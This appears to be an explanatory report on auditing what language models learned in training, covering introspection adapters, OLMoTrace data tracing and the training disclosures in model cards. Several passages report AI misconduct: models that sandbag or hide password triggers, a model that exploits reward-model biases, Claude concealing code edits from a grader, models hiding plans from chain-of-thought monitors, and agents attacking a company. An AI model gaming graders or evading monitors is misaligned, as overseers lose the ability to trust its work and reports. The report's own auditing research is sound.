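An AI investigator questions each model and makes ten guesses about its habit. A run succeeds if another model judges at least one guess correct. With the introspection adapter, the investigator succeeded in 59 per cent of runs, against 53 per cent with the next-best tool and 44 per cent with the best tool that examines a model's internal activity. Sheshadri and colleagues report a success rate of 35.5 per cent when the investigator can only chat with the model.

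The adapter's lead may be smaller than six points. Sheshadri and colleagues report 58 per cent for a tool in which a second model writes the beginnings of texts and the tested model continues them. That figure comes from a different paper and may not be strictly comparable, but it suggests that prompting can do nearly as well without any training.

Shenoy and colleagues also questioned the models directly with the adapter attached, and 50 of the 56 gave at least one correct answer. This shows that the adapter can bring out many kinds of habit, but an auditor who doesn't know the habit would still have to tell the right answer from the wrong ones.

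The grading was also lenient. The judge's instructions give the example of a model that withholds information when users might harm animals. If that model says it mentions animal welfare whatever the subject, the judge is told to mark the answer correct. An auditor would learn from this answer that the model's unusual behavior involves animals, but would be wrong about what the behavior is.

### Missed habits and invented ones

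Shenoy and colleagues also tested a model that its makers had trained to exploit the biases of the reward models used in preference training. It had 52 such biases, all serving the single goal of getting high scores from those models. Over 100 questions, the model reported 16 of the biases with the adapter and 2 without it. One of the 16 was a bias that the model had picked up without direct training. But the model never said that it was trying to get high scores. The adapter had been trained on copies that each had one habit to report, so its training hadn't covered finding what many habits have in common.

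The adapter also does worse at reporting habits that the starting model already had. The team tested this on two AuditBench models, one that gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and one that fakes solutions to impossible programming problems. Neither model reported its habit when asked directly. With the adapter, 22 to 26 per cent of answers reported the habit when the team added it after training the adapter, compared with 8 to 10 per cent when they trained the adapter on a model that already had the habit.

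This seriously limits the method's usefulness for studying commercial chatbots, because most of their behaviour comes from pretraining and the developer's post-training. A company that adapts Llama for customer service could use the method to look for what its own fine-tuning changed, but it would learn much less about the effects of Meta's earlier training.

False reports are probably the biggest practical problem. When a model has none of the habits used in training, the adapter tends to make it report one anyway. Shenoy and colleagues found this effect especially strong in the unmodified starting model, which reported many habits that only the fine-tuned copies had.

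One test used two models that deliberately underperform. With the adapter attached, they claimed some form of deliberate underperformance in 33 per cent of their answers, but comparable models without that habit did so in 15.8 per cent. At these rates, if one model in ten underperformed deliberately and an auditor asked each model one question, about four in five reports of underperformance would be false. Asking more questions would help only if the auditor knew how often harmless models give such answers, and the team had no harmless Llama 70B model for comparison. The two models also got the details wrong. In a typical answer, the model claimed it would get questions on current events wrong unless the user supplied a password, a pattern from the adapter's training copies.

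In *Imprint Reader*, Chen, Lin and Shao (2026) tried to reduce false reports by including blank and random weight changes in the training, for which the correct answer was that the model had learned nothing new. An auditor would need that to be a possible answer, since many fine-tuned models may have no hidden habit.

An adapter can also memorize its training copies. In *WaXup*, Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026) trained one on 520 copies of Qwen3 14B. After 300 steps, it had seen each copy about 18 times and could describe those copies almost perfectly, but further training made it slightly worse on AuditBench. To counter this, they averaged the weights of two copies and trained the adapter to describe both habits at once, which produces new examples without more fine-tuning. This raised the share of correct answers on AuditBench by 4.7 points, from about 15 to about 20 per cent. For models that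 had learned from documents and been penalized for confessing, the gain was only 0.36 points.

These percentages come from the Qwen versions of the AuditBench models, some of which may barely have the habits they are supposed to have. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 of them against criteria fixed in advance, which required a model to show its habit in more than half of its replies to suitable prompts, and clearly more often than ordinary Qwen3 14B. Seven passed. When one of the other six fails to report its documented habit, the reason may be that it barely has the habit, not that the adapter failed.

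### Side effects that nobody intended

All these tests used models whose makers had chosen which habit to train into them. In practice, a developer is more likely to worry about side effects, such as whether fine-tuning on ordinary customer-service conversations has made a chatbot more willing to help with fraud. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, studied such changes in 213 fine-tuned models that other people had published.

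Nobody had written descriptions of these side effects, so the team measured them. It gave each fine-tuned model and the model it started from 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories, and a judge model scored each reply from 1 to 5 for how fully it complied. If the average score for cyberattacks rose from 1.5 to 2.5, for example, the model had become riskier in that category. The team then trained the adapter to report such changes. It also designed a modified adapter that processes the output of the original weights separately from the changes made by fine-tuning.

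The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the choices were "safer", "unchanged" and "riskier". All results are for fine-tuned models that were not used to train the adapters.

| Method | Qwen3 14B, familiar categories | Gemma 3 12B, familiar categories | Qwen3 14B, new categories | Gemma 3 12B, new categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common training answer every time | 64.6 | 53.7 | 48.4 | 51.0 |
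| Model without an adapter | 12.9 | 29.4 | 22.3 | 31.8 |
| Simple classifier on internal activity | 66.4 | 50.9 | 45.0 | 47.1 |
| Standard adapter | 71.6 | 52.7 | 47.0 | 43.6 |
| Modified adapter | 72.6 | 60.6 | 56.3 | 51.9 |

Both adapters did far better than the models alone. Always giving the same answer is a harder baseline to beat, and the standard adapter beat it in only one of the four columns. The modified adapter beat it in all four, though by less than a point for Gemma in new categories.

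Accuracy overstates the value of the constant answer, because a method that never says "riskier" is useless for finding risks. On macro-F1, which gives the three answers equal weight, the modified adapter scored 43.5 for Qwen in new categories, compared with 21.7 for the constant answer. For Gemma, it scored 26.3, below the 31.3 expected from random guessing. The test set was also small, about a tenth of the 213 models. Yoshida and colleagues conclude that the classification results alone do not show a clear practical advantage over the simple classifier.

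A model with an adapter can also write a report of what changed, which the classifier cannot do. These reports scored higher than those of models without an adapter in every setting, and the modified adapter did best. A language model wrote the reference reports by comparing replies from before and after fine-tuning. A developer with both models could make that comparison directly, but would have to run all the prompts.

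### Who can use it, and for what

An introspection adapter can provide leads for a developer or auditor who has the model's weights. Training one requires hundreds of fine-tuned copies of a starting model, and the adapter works only on models derived from that starting model. Once trained, it can be used on any number of them with little extra effort. If one of them reports that it adds mistakes when asked to fix spelling, the auditor can test this by giving it a page of misspelled text. Such a check would catch many false reports, but it would not reveal habits that the adapter missed. The method is also less proven for models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning, which Boëlle and colleagues describe as a remaining challenge.

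A user of a closed chatbot cannot run the test, because the adapter changes the model's weights and a chat window or API accepts only text. Asking the chatbot to behave as though it had an adapter would produce another ordinary self-report. The company could run the test and publish the answers, but users would then have to rely on the company's account of them.

Even with full access to the weights, the method mostly recovers how fine-tuning changed the model's behaviour, not which dataset was used. One reason is that the adapter learns to produce descriptions such as "I add mistakes when asked to fix spelling", which don't identify the source of the examples. Different training answers would not fully solve this, because two datasets can produce the same behaviour and similar changes in the weights.

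The news add-on built by Goel and colleagues came closest to describing a dataset. Each copy had trained on 100 invented stories about one event, such as a dragon boat race in Vancouver, and the add-on could usually recover a headline that summed them up, although the headline was not in the stories. One headline could sum up the dataset only because every story was about the same event. *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (2026) instead infers the subject area of the training data from the file of weight changes. It presents this as a starting point, and a subject area is much less specific than a list of documents.

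Individual facts seem to be harder to recover than habits. Chen and colleagues trained one model to describe both kinds of weight change, using only facts that the starting model did not know but could answer questions about after fine-tuning. Given 100 attempts at each new weight change, the trained model produced at least one correct description for 16 per cent of habits and 2 per cent of facts. The facts were in the weights, but the model had to find them without a question that mentioned the subject. Someone who asks a chatbot what it was trained on doesn't mention the subject either.

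## Tracing a model's words to its data when everything is published

When a developer publishes its training data, people can search the data themselves instead of asking the model about it. This requires a fully open model. *Apertus 1.5* describes such models as increasingly rare because language models have become complex and expensive to build. Still, several organizations released new ones in 2026.

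### The current fully open models

After Olmo 3, Ai2 introduced Olmo Hybrid, a model with 7 billion weights, in March 2026 and Olmicro in November. Olmicro consists of five small base models with checkpoints, training code and evaluations. *Introducing Olmicro* (Wiggers, 2026) presents it as a research tool in the tradition of Pythia, a group of models from 2023 whose checkpoints researchers have used to study memorization. The largest recent release is K2 Horizon, from the Abu Dhabi research institute IFM. It includes six models, according to CNA's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code*.

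| Release | Date | Weights per model | Published besides the final weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | November 2025 | 7 and 32 billion | Data, code, checkpoints, training logs |
| K2 Horizon | September 2026 | Up to 375 billion | Data, code, methods, checkpoints |
| Instella-MoE | September 2026 | 16 billion | Data mixtures, code, settings, checkpoints |
| Apertus 1.5 | October 2026 | 8 and 70 billion | List of datasets, code, checkpoints, charter of values |

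These developers publish their data in different forms. Ai2 lets people download the Olmo corpus. The Apertus team, led by ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss supercomputing centre CSCS, lists the public datasets it used, with their versions and licences, and provides the code that prepares them. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* promises data mixtures, which give the share of each dataset. Someone who has only a list or a mixture must rebuild the corpus before searching it.

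Definitions of "fully open" vary as well. The standard in *Project Greenhouse* (2026) would exclude Tülu 3, for example, because of its Llama base.

A list of datasets can also be wrong. In the first training run for the smaller Apertus 1.5, the launch scripts left out the English web, mathematics and code datasets because the files were in personal directories and nobody had a complete list of them. The model got worse at text tasks, and the team started again. If the team had released that model with the planned list, outsiders would have looked for its sources in datasets the run had never used.

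### How OLMoTrace works

Sometimes a developer can trace a model's words to its training data by eye. While inspecting checkpoints, the Apertus team saw that its pretrained model occasionally repeated instructions for writing image captions. Fragments of those instructions had remained in the captions of a public dataset.

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that finds such matches automatically. It takes a finished answer from one of Ai2's chatbots and searches the chatbot's training data for the same words. For the 32-billion-weight version of Olmo 2, that data consists of 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens, from pretraining through post-training.

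Reading the whole corpus for every answer would take far too long, so Ai2 prepares an index that sorts every position in the corpus by the text that begins there, much as a dictionary sorts words. A program can find a phrase by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about 42 steps for 4.6 trillion entries. If the full phrase is missing, the entries next to where it would have been show how much of its beginning appears in the corpus.

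In one example, Olmo wrote "The space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair" in an answer. The tool starts at each word of the answer and looks for the longest matching run of words in the corpus. Starting at "The", it finds all ten words. Starting at "space", it finds the last nine, but drops this match because the longer one contains it. A match can't continue past a full stop or a line break, and it can't begin or end in the middle of a word.

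Most matches are ordinary phrases that nobody would want to trace. To remove them, the tool calculates a score for each match:

P = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ

Each f is one token's share of the corpus. If "one", "of" and "the" make up 0.2, 2 and 4 per cent of the corpus, "one of the" scores 1.6 in a million. If "space" is one token in 10,000 and "needle" one in 100,000, "space needle" scores one in a billion. Low scores indicate long or unusual phrases, and the tool keeps the lowest-scoring matches, one for every 20 tokens of the answer. Liu and colleagues first tried keeping the longest matches, but those led to less relevant documents.

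For each remaining match, the tool retrieves up to ten documents, choosing at random if there are more. It merges overlapping matches and merges excerpts from the same document. It then ranks the documents by how well their wording fits the user's question and the whole answer, and highlights the matches in the answer. The Space Needle sentence led to ten documents, the maximum, so the corpus may contain many more. The user can open a document to read the surrounding text and, for most pretraining documents, find the address of the original web page.

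Liu and colleagues timed the tool on 98 conversations, with answers averaging 458 tokens. Finding the matches and retrieving the documents took 4.46 seconds on average. The tool needs no graphics processors, but it stores its index on 40 terabytes of fast disks.

### Why a match does not prove a cause

Liu and colleagues warn against treating the retrieved documents as the cause of an answer, or even as support for it. If ten pages contain the Space Needle sentence, deleting any one of them would probably not change Olmo's answer. Olmo might also have learned the date from pages with different wording and put the sentence together itself. The match is ten words long, much shorter than the 50 tokens researchers usually require as evidence of memorization.

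Some matches are even less informative. In an example from *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the tool splits a short biography of Celine Dion into fragments. One fragment, "performing at a young age and gained", could come from a page about almost any singer. In another case, Olmo wrote a story in the style of Tolkien, and the tool matched "I'm going on an adventure" to a piece of fan fiction. That line is famous from the 2012 film of *The Hobbit*, so the fan fiction is probably one of many pages that repeat it.

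The documents are often only loosely related to the answer. A human expert rated their relevance from 0 to 3. The top document for each answer averaged 1.90, and the top five averaged 1.43. After further adjustments, GPT-4o's ratings averaged 1.82 for the top document and 1.50 for the top five.

A document can also influence an answer without sharing a long phrase with it. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a preliminary test on computer code with renamed variables and functions. OLMoTrace did well on passages of seven tokens. On passages longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 points below a competing method on a measure of how high each method ranked the true source. Each changed name breaks a long match into short pieces, which also occur in many other programs.

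To establish that a document caused an answer, researchers would have to retrain the model without that document and compare the answers. One training run of the larger Olmo 3 costs $2.75 million, so nobody will do this for individual web pages. A cheaper approach uses the training calculations to estimate how much each example contributed to an answer, but Liu and colleagues consider it impractical for trillions of tokens. *TRAK* (2023) tests a method of this kind on a much smaller problem. The researchers fine-tune a model on a set of short texts, select the facts it gets right only after fine-tuning, and check whether the method finds the texts that state those facts. This design shows that fine-tuning taught the model a fact, but not which of several texts did so.

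A complete index is better at showing that text is absent from the training data. If a search finds no copy of a sentence, the model cannot have learned that exact wording from the corpus. Failing to extract a sentence from a closed chatbot doesn't show that the sentence was absent from its training data.

### Where self-descriptions enter a model

The same kind of index can show when a chatbot learned its way of talking about itself. Šekrst gave the same test items to 66 pretraining checkpoints, 34 from Pythia and 32 from Olmo 2. She also tested Olmo 2 after each of three post-training stages, collecting about 90,000 continuations in total. She then counted phrases in four datasets: the Pile, Pythia's pretraining corpus; Dolma, a stand-in for Olmo 2's; the example dialogues used in Olmo 2's post-training; and the preference pairs used there. The table gives occurrences per billion tokens.

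| Phrase | Pile | Dolma | Example dialogues | Preference pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| as an AI, I | 0.02 | 0.09 | 6,837 | 2,750 |
| I don't have personal opinions | 0 | 0.04 | 224 | 142 |
| I don't have feelings | 2.4 | 2.9 | 175 | 203 |
| I don't have time | 226 | 366 | 106 | 165 |

Like "as an AI language model", the standard denials of an inner life are rare in the pretraining text and common in the example dialogues. "I don't have feelings" is less rare in the pretraining text than the other denials, probably because people also say it about each other. "I don't have time", an ordinary human phrase, shows the opposite pattern.

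Olmo 2 did not pick up the denials during pretraining, although Šekrst had expected it to because Dolma contains conversations with chatbots. She gave the model the words "As an AI language model, I don't have" and compared the probabilities of six possible next words. At the end of the main pretraining stage, the probability was 96 per cent for "access" and 0.1 per cent for "feelings". After training on the example dialogues, it was about 24 per cent for "access" and 25 per cent for "feelings".

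The pretrained model already made some first-person statements as an AI, but 74 per cent of them came in response to the opening of a story about a chatbot. Such statements appeared in 1.8 per cent of its continuations across all the prompts, and the example dialogues raised this to 31.1 per cent. When Šekrst asked direct questions, mostly about feelings and experiences, preference training raised the share of denials from 44 to 61 per cent and lowered the share of affirmations from 25 to 12 per cent.

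These self-descriptions also depend on the format of the conversation. The finished model spoke as an AI in 33.8 per cent of continuations with the chat markers and 5.2 per cent without them. Part of this drop may instead be because plain text is unusual input for a model trained on chats.

The models had only 410 million to 1.4 billion weights, and a commercial chatbot goes through far more post-training. Šekrst did not retrain the model without the phrases, so something else in the example dialogues may have contributed to the change. The counts for the preference pairs include both the better and the worse answers, so they don't show that this training rewarded the phrases. But because Ai2 has published the dialogues and the code, another team could delete the phrases and repeat the training, which nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic could do for those companies' chatbots.

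### Access for people, not for the model

Publishing a training corpus does not give the model access to it, and OLMoTrace does not either, because it starts only after the model has finished its answer.

Anyone can look up which version of each dataset the team used to train Apertus 1.5. But the team kept knowledge-cutoff dates out of the training conversations, so that developers who adapt the model don't inherit an outdated one. The default system prompt doesn't contain a date either, so a model asked for its cutoff will probably have to guess. The prompt does include the fact that the developers built the model by continuing the pretraining of an earlier Apertus, so the model could answer a question about that by copying from the prompt.

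A developer could give a chatbot a tool for searching the index. The chatbot could then check whether a particular blog post was in its training corpus and how many copies there were. Its answer would be as reliable as the search, but it would not be a sign of self-knowledge, because a competitor's chatbot with the same tool could give the same answer.

### The case for and against publishing whole datasets

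Tracing is one of several reasons to publish. *Instella* (2025) argues that secret training data prevents other researchers from reproducing a model and makes it hard to check whether that data included test questions. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) adds that studying a model meaningfully requires information about its data and training. It also warns of "open-washing", in which developers call their models open for the reputational or legal benefits without releasing everything openness requires.

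Publishing training data exposes developers to two legal risks. Authors can search a public corpus for their books, whereas with a secret one they must rely on extracting text from the model or on a court order. Offering copies for download may also require permission that the developer doesn't have, even where training on them is lawful. But from the public's point of view, the first risk is a poor argument for secrecy, because publication would only reveal what the developer had already done.

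The Apertus team reduces the risk by avoiding paywalled sources and excluding material whose licence bars commercial use. If a website's owner blocks crawlers, the team also removes pages collected from that site before the block. It leaves out a random selection of tokens when it scores the model's predictions, which makes it harder for the model to memorize long passages. As a result, OLMoTrace should also find fewer long matches.

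These rules still involve compromises. For one large collection of web pages with images, the team removed only sites known to have opted out, which made up about 2 per cent of the data. This treats a missing record as permission, but keeping only images from sites whose crawling rules were on record would have removed about 96 per cent. Some other datasets don't record which page an image came from, so the team could not check them for objections.

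Personal data is a better reason to withhold parts of a corpus. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their tool makes private details, copyrighted text and offensive material easier to find. The Apertus team filters personal information out of its text, but no filter catches everything, and a developer can't recall a corpus that others have already copied. A company that trains on its users' conversations, as Anthropic does, could hardly publish them. But it could still publish its web data, so personal data doesn't justify keeping the whole corpus secret.

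Competition matters most to companies that sell access to their models. Choosing and filtering data takes many experiments, and if a company publishes its data, competitors could use the results for free, which might reduce its advantage. A university loses little by sharing its data. Open projects already benefit from this kind of sharing, and the Apertus mixture, for example, includes datasets from Nvidia and Hugging Face.

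There is less evidence that openness makes a model worse. *Apertus 1.5* acknowledges that fully open models still trail open-weight ones. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 scores 54.6 on mathematics, while Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 8B scores 67.2. But Alibaba trained its model on 36 trillion tokens, six times as many, and used more than six times the computing power, which could explain the gap even if openness had no effect. IFM's founder, Eric Xing, told Reuters that openness and competitive performance are compatible, though he was promoting K2 Horizon at the time.

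A company could also let people search its corpus without letting them download it. Liu and colleagues point out that OLMoTrace works for any model whose provider has the full training data, and they have released the core of the software for free. The company could hide personal details and show only short excerpts. Users could check whether a sentence was in the index, but they would have to trust that the company had indexed the whole corpus.

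## What model cards and system cards say about training

Companies that sell chatbots generally do not publish their training data or a searchable index of it. They make most of their voluntary disclosures in model cards and system cards. These documents go back to academic proposals from before ChatGPT that called for much more detail about data than most companies now provide.

### From datasheets to system cards

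Timnit Gebru and colleagues circulated the first version of *Datasheets for Datasets* in 2018. They borrowed the idea from electronics, where manufacturers supply a datasheet with each component. The paper lists questions for dataset builders about why they built the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, and who will maintain it. Some of the questions are awkward for a company, such as who collected the data, what they were paid, and whether the people in the data agreed to its use. An honest datasheet for Bard's training data would have shown whether it included Gmail data.

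Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019. They wanted developers to break down test results by group, for example by giving a smile detector's error rates for older and younger people. They asked for less detail about training data. If a developer couldn't describe the data in full, basic facts would be enough, such as how the examples were distributed among the relevant groups. A company could therefore publish a model card while keeping most details of its data secret.

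OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 listed five datasets, with their sizes and shares of the training mix, but didn't explain where two collections of books came from. The GPT-4 technical report of March 2023 disclosed much less. It runs to about 100 pages, but OpenAI withheld the model's size, the computing power, the make-up of the data and the training method, citing competition and safety. It disclosed only that the data included public text and text licensed from other companies. Competition is a plausible reason to keep training details secret, but safety is a weaker reason to withhold the data sources, since knowing that a corpus included a certain newspaper would hardly help anyone build a dangerous model.

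OpenAI also published a system card with GPT-4 that covered the model's risks and the precautions against them. Later documents have grown mostly by adding material on those two subjects. The blogger thezvi counts 14 pages in Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon and 217 in the model's safety report, in a post also titled *Gemini 4 Argon*.

### What the current cards disclose

The table compares the section on data and training in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) with the summary of Claude Opus 5.5 that Anthropic (2026) published on its Transparency Hub. The Hub is a website with a short version of each system card.

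| Subject | OpenAI on GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic on Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Data sources | "Diverse datasets" | Public online information, public and private datasets, user data, output of other models |
| Quantity | Not given | Not given |
| Cutoff | Not given | Not given |
| User data | Not mentioned | Listed without details |
| Filtering | A pipeline that reduces personal information, among other things | Several methods, including deduplication and classification |
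| Human labour | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Reinforcement learning | Teaches models to reason before they answer | Not named; "substantial post-training" towards the values in Claude's constitution |
| Length | About 110 words | About 85 words |

OpenAI's 110 words make up about 0.3 per cent of the card. Only the first sentence concerns data, and it begins "Like OpenAI's other models". The rest describes reasoning models in general, so nothing in the section distinguishes Astra's training from that of its predecessors. OpenAI's legally required *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers types and quantities of data. It is dated 2 September, the day before the card, so OpenAI could have included that information in the card too.

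Other facts about Astra's training appear later in the card, where they help explain a safety result. OpenAI trained the model to refuse more readily with users flagged as potentially high-risk. It also trained Astra against attacks from GPT-Red, a program that tries to make models break their rules. OpenAI built special rules for users under 18 into post-training, and the card gives more detail about how Astra was taught to talk to teenagers than about the text it learned from.

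Anthropic lists more kinds of data, but its wording varies between models released within a few months of one another. The summary for Claude Opus 5.5 mentions user data without qualification. For Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic specifies data that users included in feedback or bug reports or explicitly allowed it to use. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, it says only that the mix "may also include" such data, although Anthropic presumably knows whether it does. The system card for Claude Fable 5 doesn't list user data. Readers can't tell whether these differences reflect different training data or just different drafts of a standard paragraph.

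Full system cards give training a little more space. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 has a section on crowd workers, the people hired for small tasks such as comparing answers, but the table of contents shows it starting on the same page as the sections on training data and the usage policy. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi skips the card's introduction, which contains all three sections, because it is unchanged, "as usual".

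Companies can disclose the amount of training data in a single line. One of NVIDIA's model cards lists more than 20 trillion tokens of text. Cutoff dates are just as short, but Anthropic puts them on a help page, *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, which lists January 2026 for Claude Opus 4.7 and August 2025 for Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The shared date might mean that Anthropic used much of the same data for all three, but the page doesn't address that.

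Google does include a cutoff in its model card for Gemini 4 Argon. According to thezvi, the card gives the date as March 2026 and warns that the model's knowledge may be older in some fields. That warning fits the tests in which models' knowledge of news events extended much later than their knowledge of share prices. thezvi found only the usual data sources and typical techniques in the card. Google DeepMind's longer *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) doesn't give them much more space, since its section on model training starts on page 8 and the next section starts on page 9.

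A year earlier, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) had promised more information about the training dataset than previous cards. Google lists public datasets, crawled web pages, licensed data, synthetic data, material from its own workforce, and data from users of its products and services. It says its use of user data depends on its terms of service and users' settings, but it doesn't name the products, so the list can't answer the question Bard raised about Gmail.

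Some of Google's cards contain even less. The training data section of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* only refers readers to the card for Gemini 3.6 Flash, the model Google started from. The older card was last updated on 21 July 2026 and the newer one on 13 August, according to Google DeepMind's list of model cards, *Model cards*. If Google trained the newer model on additional data in between, the older card is unlikely to describe that data.

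### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored companies' disclosures since 2023. The third edition of their index, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), assessed 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Foundation models are large models that developers can adapt for many purposes, and they include the models behind chatbots. The scores date from December 2025, before any of the models in the table above existed.

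Twenty of the 100 indicators concern training data: 12 on how the company acquired the data, three on how it processed the data, and five on properties such as size and languages. For each way of acquiring data, the team asks for the five largest sources, which is more than the cards normally disclose. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, which contains Google's answers and the team's scores, shows that Google received no point when it answered the question about user data with a general description of its pretraining dataset. The words "user data" in the summary for Claude Opus 5.5 would probably receive no point either.

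Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave companies an average of 40.69 points. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for last with 14. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Six companies, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, received no points for information about the models themselves, such as their size and architecture.

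Meta lost 29 points, about half of its 2024 score. Of the six companies that have been in every edition, it ranked first in 2023 and last in 2025. DeepSeek and Alibaba also publish their models' weights, but scored only 32 and 26. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses did much better. They averaged about five times as many points as the rest for disclosing the resources that go into a model, such as data and computing power. Business customers may be in a better position to demand this information, although the Index doesn't test this explanation.

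The average has fallen 17 points from 58 in 2024, but the two editions are not directly comparable. DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney were new to the Index and averaged 21.5. Without them, the 2025 average would be about 49, so they account for roughly half of the fall. Five companies from the 2024 edition were missing in 2025. The team also changed many indicators, making several harder to satisfy, so a company could lose points without withdrawing any information.

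The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report on their practices also fell, from 74 per cent in 2024 to 30 per cent in 2025. The 2024 reports had made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators per company, so fewer reports probably meant lower scores. When a company didn't submit one, as with Anthropic and xAI, the team gathered what was already public. Wan and colleagues still found some clear reversals. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but it didn't in 2025.

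A high score also doesn't mean that a company's statements are true. On one indicator, a company gets credit for naming its web crawler and explaining how websites can opt out, whether or not the crawler behaves as described. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026), for example, names ClaudeBot and explains that it obeys websites' instructions to crawlers "where appropriate". A company could also fully answer the question about its five largest sources without mentioning a smaller one that it would rather not discuss.

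### Claims about how training was done

Developers also use the cards to say which training decisions made a model better or safer. Outsiders can often test whether the model has the claimed quality, but not whether the training decision produced it.

OpenAI reports that Astra behaves better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misconduct. OpenAI mentions improvements to the composition of the pretraining data and to grading during reinforcement learning, but the section on training describes neither. Even if independent testers found the same improvement, they would not know how much of it came from the data.

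Claims about what a developer left out are no easier to check. According to thezvi, Anthropic deliberately avoided training Claude Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks, which helps explain why it is worse than Claude Mythos 5 at combining several software flaws into one attack. But thezvi suspects that Opus 5 is also a smaller model, and smaller models tend to be worse at complex tasks. Either difference could produce the same test results. Anthropic could separate the two effects by training a second version of Opus 5 on the missing tasks as well. It does make variants for testing, such as a version of Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training that it used in one evaluation.

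A similar problem affects statements about the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Developers monitor this text for signs that a model is planning something it shouldn't do. If a grader penalized such plans during reinforcement learning, the model might learn to carry them out without writing them down. Anthropic says in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 that its practice is not to train on the chain of thought. Readers can't confirm this without the grading software and the training records, and Anthropic itself could be mistaken if one of many graders received the wrong text.

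OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. Training with a grader that could read the reasoning might cause this difference. But OpenAI also found that Astra has more control over what it writes there and broke fewer safety rules overall, which would leave it with less to reveal. The test result alone can't show which explanation is right.

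Readers also have to trust developers about how training and testing are related. OpenAI tested Astra on a fixed set of prompts designed to make it give dangerous help. Half of them came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. A model trained against one attacker may do well against that attacker and badly against others, so the results are better evidence of general resistance if OpenAI kept this attacker separate from training. Readers can't check this because they have neither the prompts nor the training data.

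In this case OpenAI at least described the separation. Its original card was less clear about the alignment tests, which check whether the model acts as its developer intends. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added an explanation of which tests it had built after training and a warning that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. Wan and colleagues found that in 2025 no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test data.

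### Corrections and unexpected results

Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5 originally described this overlap incorrectly. The card included results on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples. Anthropic first reported that, of these puzzles, it had trained the model only on the public training set. In a correction dated 24 November 2025, it said it had combined the public training and test puzzles, reshuffled them, and trained on the result.

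The mistake mattered because the original chart showed scores on the public test set. A model that can solve 60 per cent of unfamiliar puzzles would score 80 per cent if it had trained on half of the test puzzles and memorized their answers. Anthropic replaced the chart with scores that the ARC Foundation had reported on a semi-private set, which Anthropic says it did not train on. The changelog doesn't give the difference between the scores in the two charts.

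Whoever wrote the original statement evidently had the wrong information about part of the training data, even though the company had the correct information. The Apertus team had a similar problem when its launch scripts left out datasets it had planned to use. A large training project involves many people and files, so even an honest developer can make mistakes in a model card and needs to check it against the records of what it ran.

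Those records leave out some things developers need to know. In a summary on its Transparency Hub, Anthropic discloses that during some training exercises Claude concealed edits to its code so that an automated grader would accept the work. The grader was meant to reward good code, but if it missed the concealment, training could have encouraged Claude to conceal edits again. The summary doesn't give the number of such attempts or explain how they affected the finished model.

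Anthropic used records of these sessions to test whether its models would admit to the hidden changes. It asked each model to summarize the work, without asking about the changes directly. Claude Sonnet 5.5 mentioned them 96.2 per cent of the time, about as often as Opus 5.5 and more often than the other Claude models tested. This is a good result for honesty, but the model had the record in its context, and an ordinary user has no such record to give it. The test doesn't show that Sonnet 5.5 could describe such episodes from its weights.

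Developers have also revised their views of finished models. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that its models would behave in unintended ways from "very low" to "low", saying that incidents during cybersecurity testing had made it less certain. OpenAI tightened its controls on training and testing after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, and acknowledges that the incident revealed vulnerabilities. Both companies had far more information about their models than any outsider, but still learned something important from events they had not expected.

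Developers also correct cards after publication, so it matters which version someone quotes. On 22 September, nearly three weeks after publication, OpenAI changed Astra's scores on HealthBench, a medical test, because it had set up the original test incorrectly. OpenAI's changelog lists what changed and when. Google's list of model cards includes the date of the Gemini 4 Argon card's update, 13 October, but doesn't describe the change.

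Such an admission is more credible than a favourable claim, because the company has little reason to invent it. But the public hears only about problems that a company has found and decided to publish. If Anthropic had not discovered its mistake about the ARC puzzles, the card would have looked just as reliable to readers. A card without corrections may describe a training run that went as planned, or one whose mistakes nobody has noticed. The ARC mistake was easier to correct because Anthropic could compare the card with its records of the data, whereas it had to test Claude to find out what the model had learned from hiding code changes.

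## What disclosure laws have made developers publish

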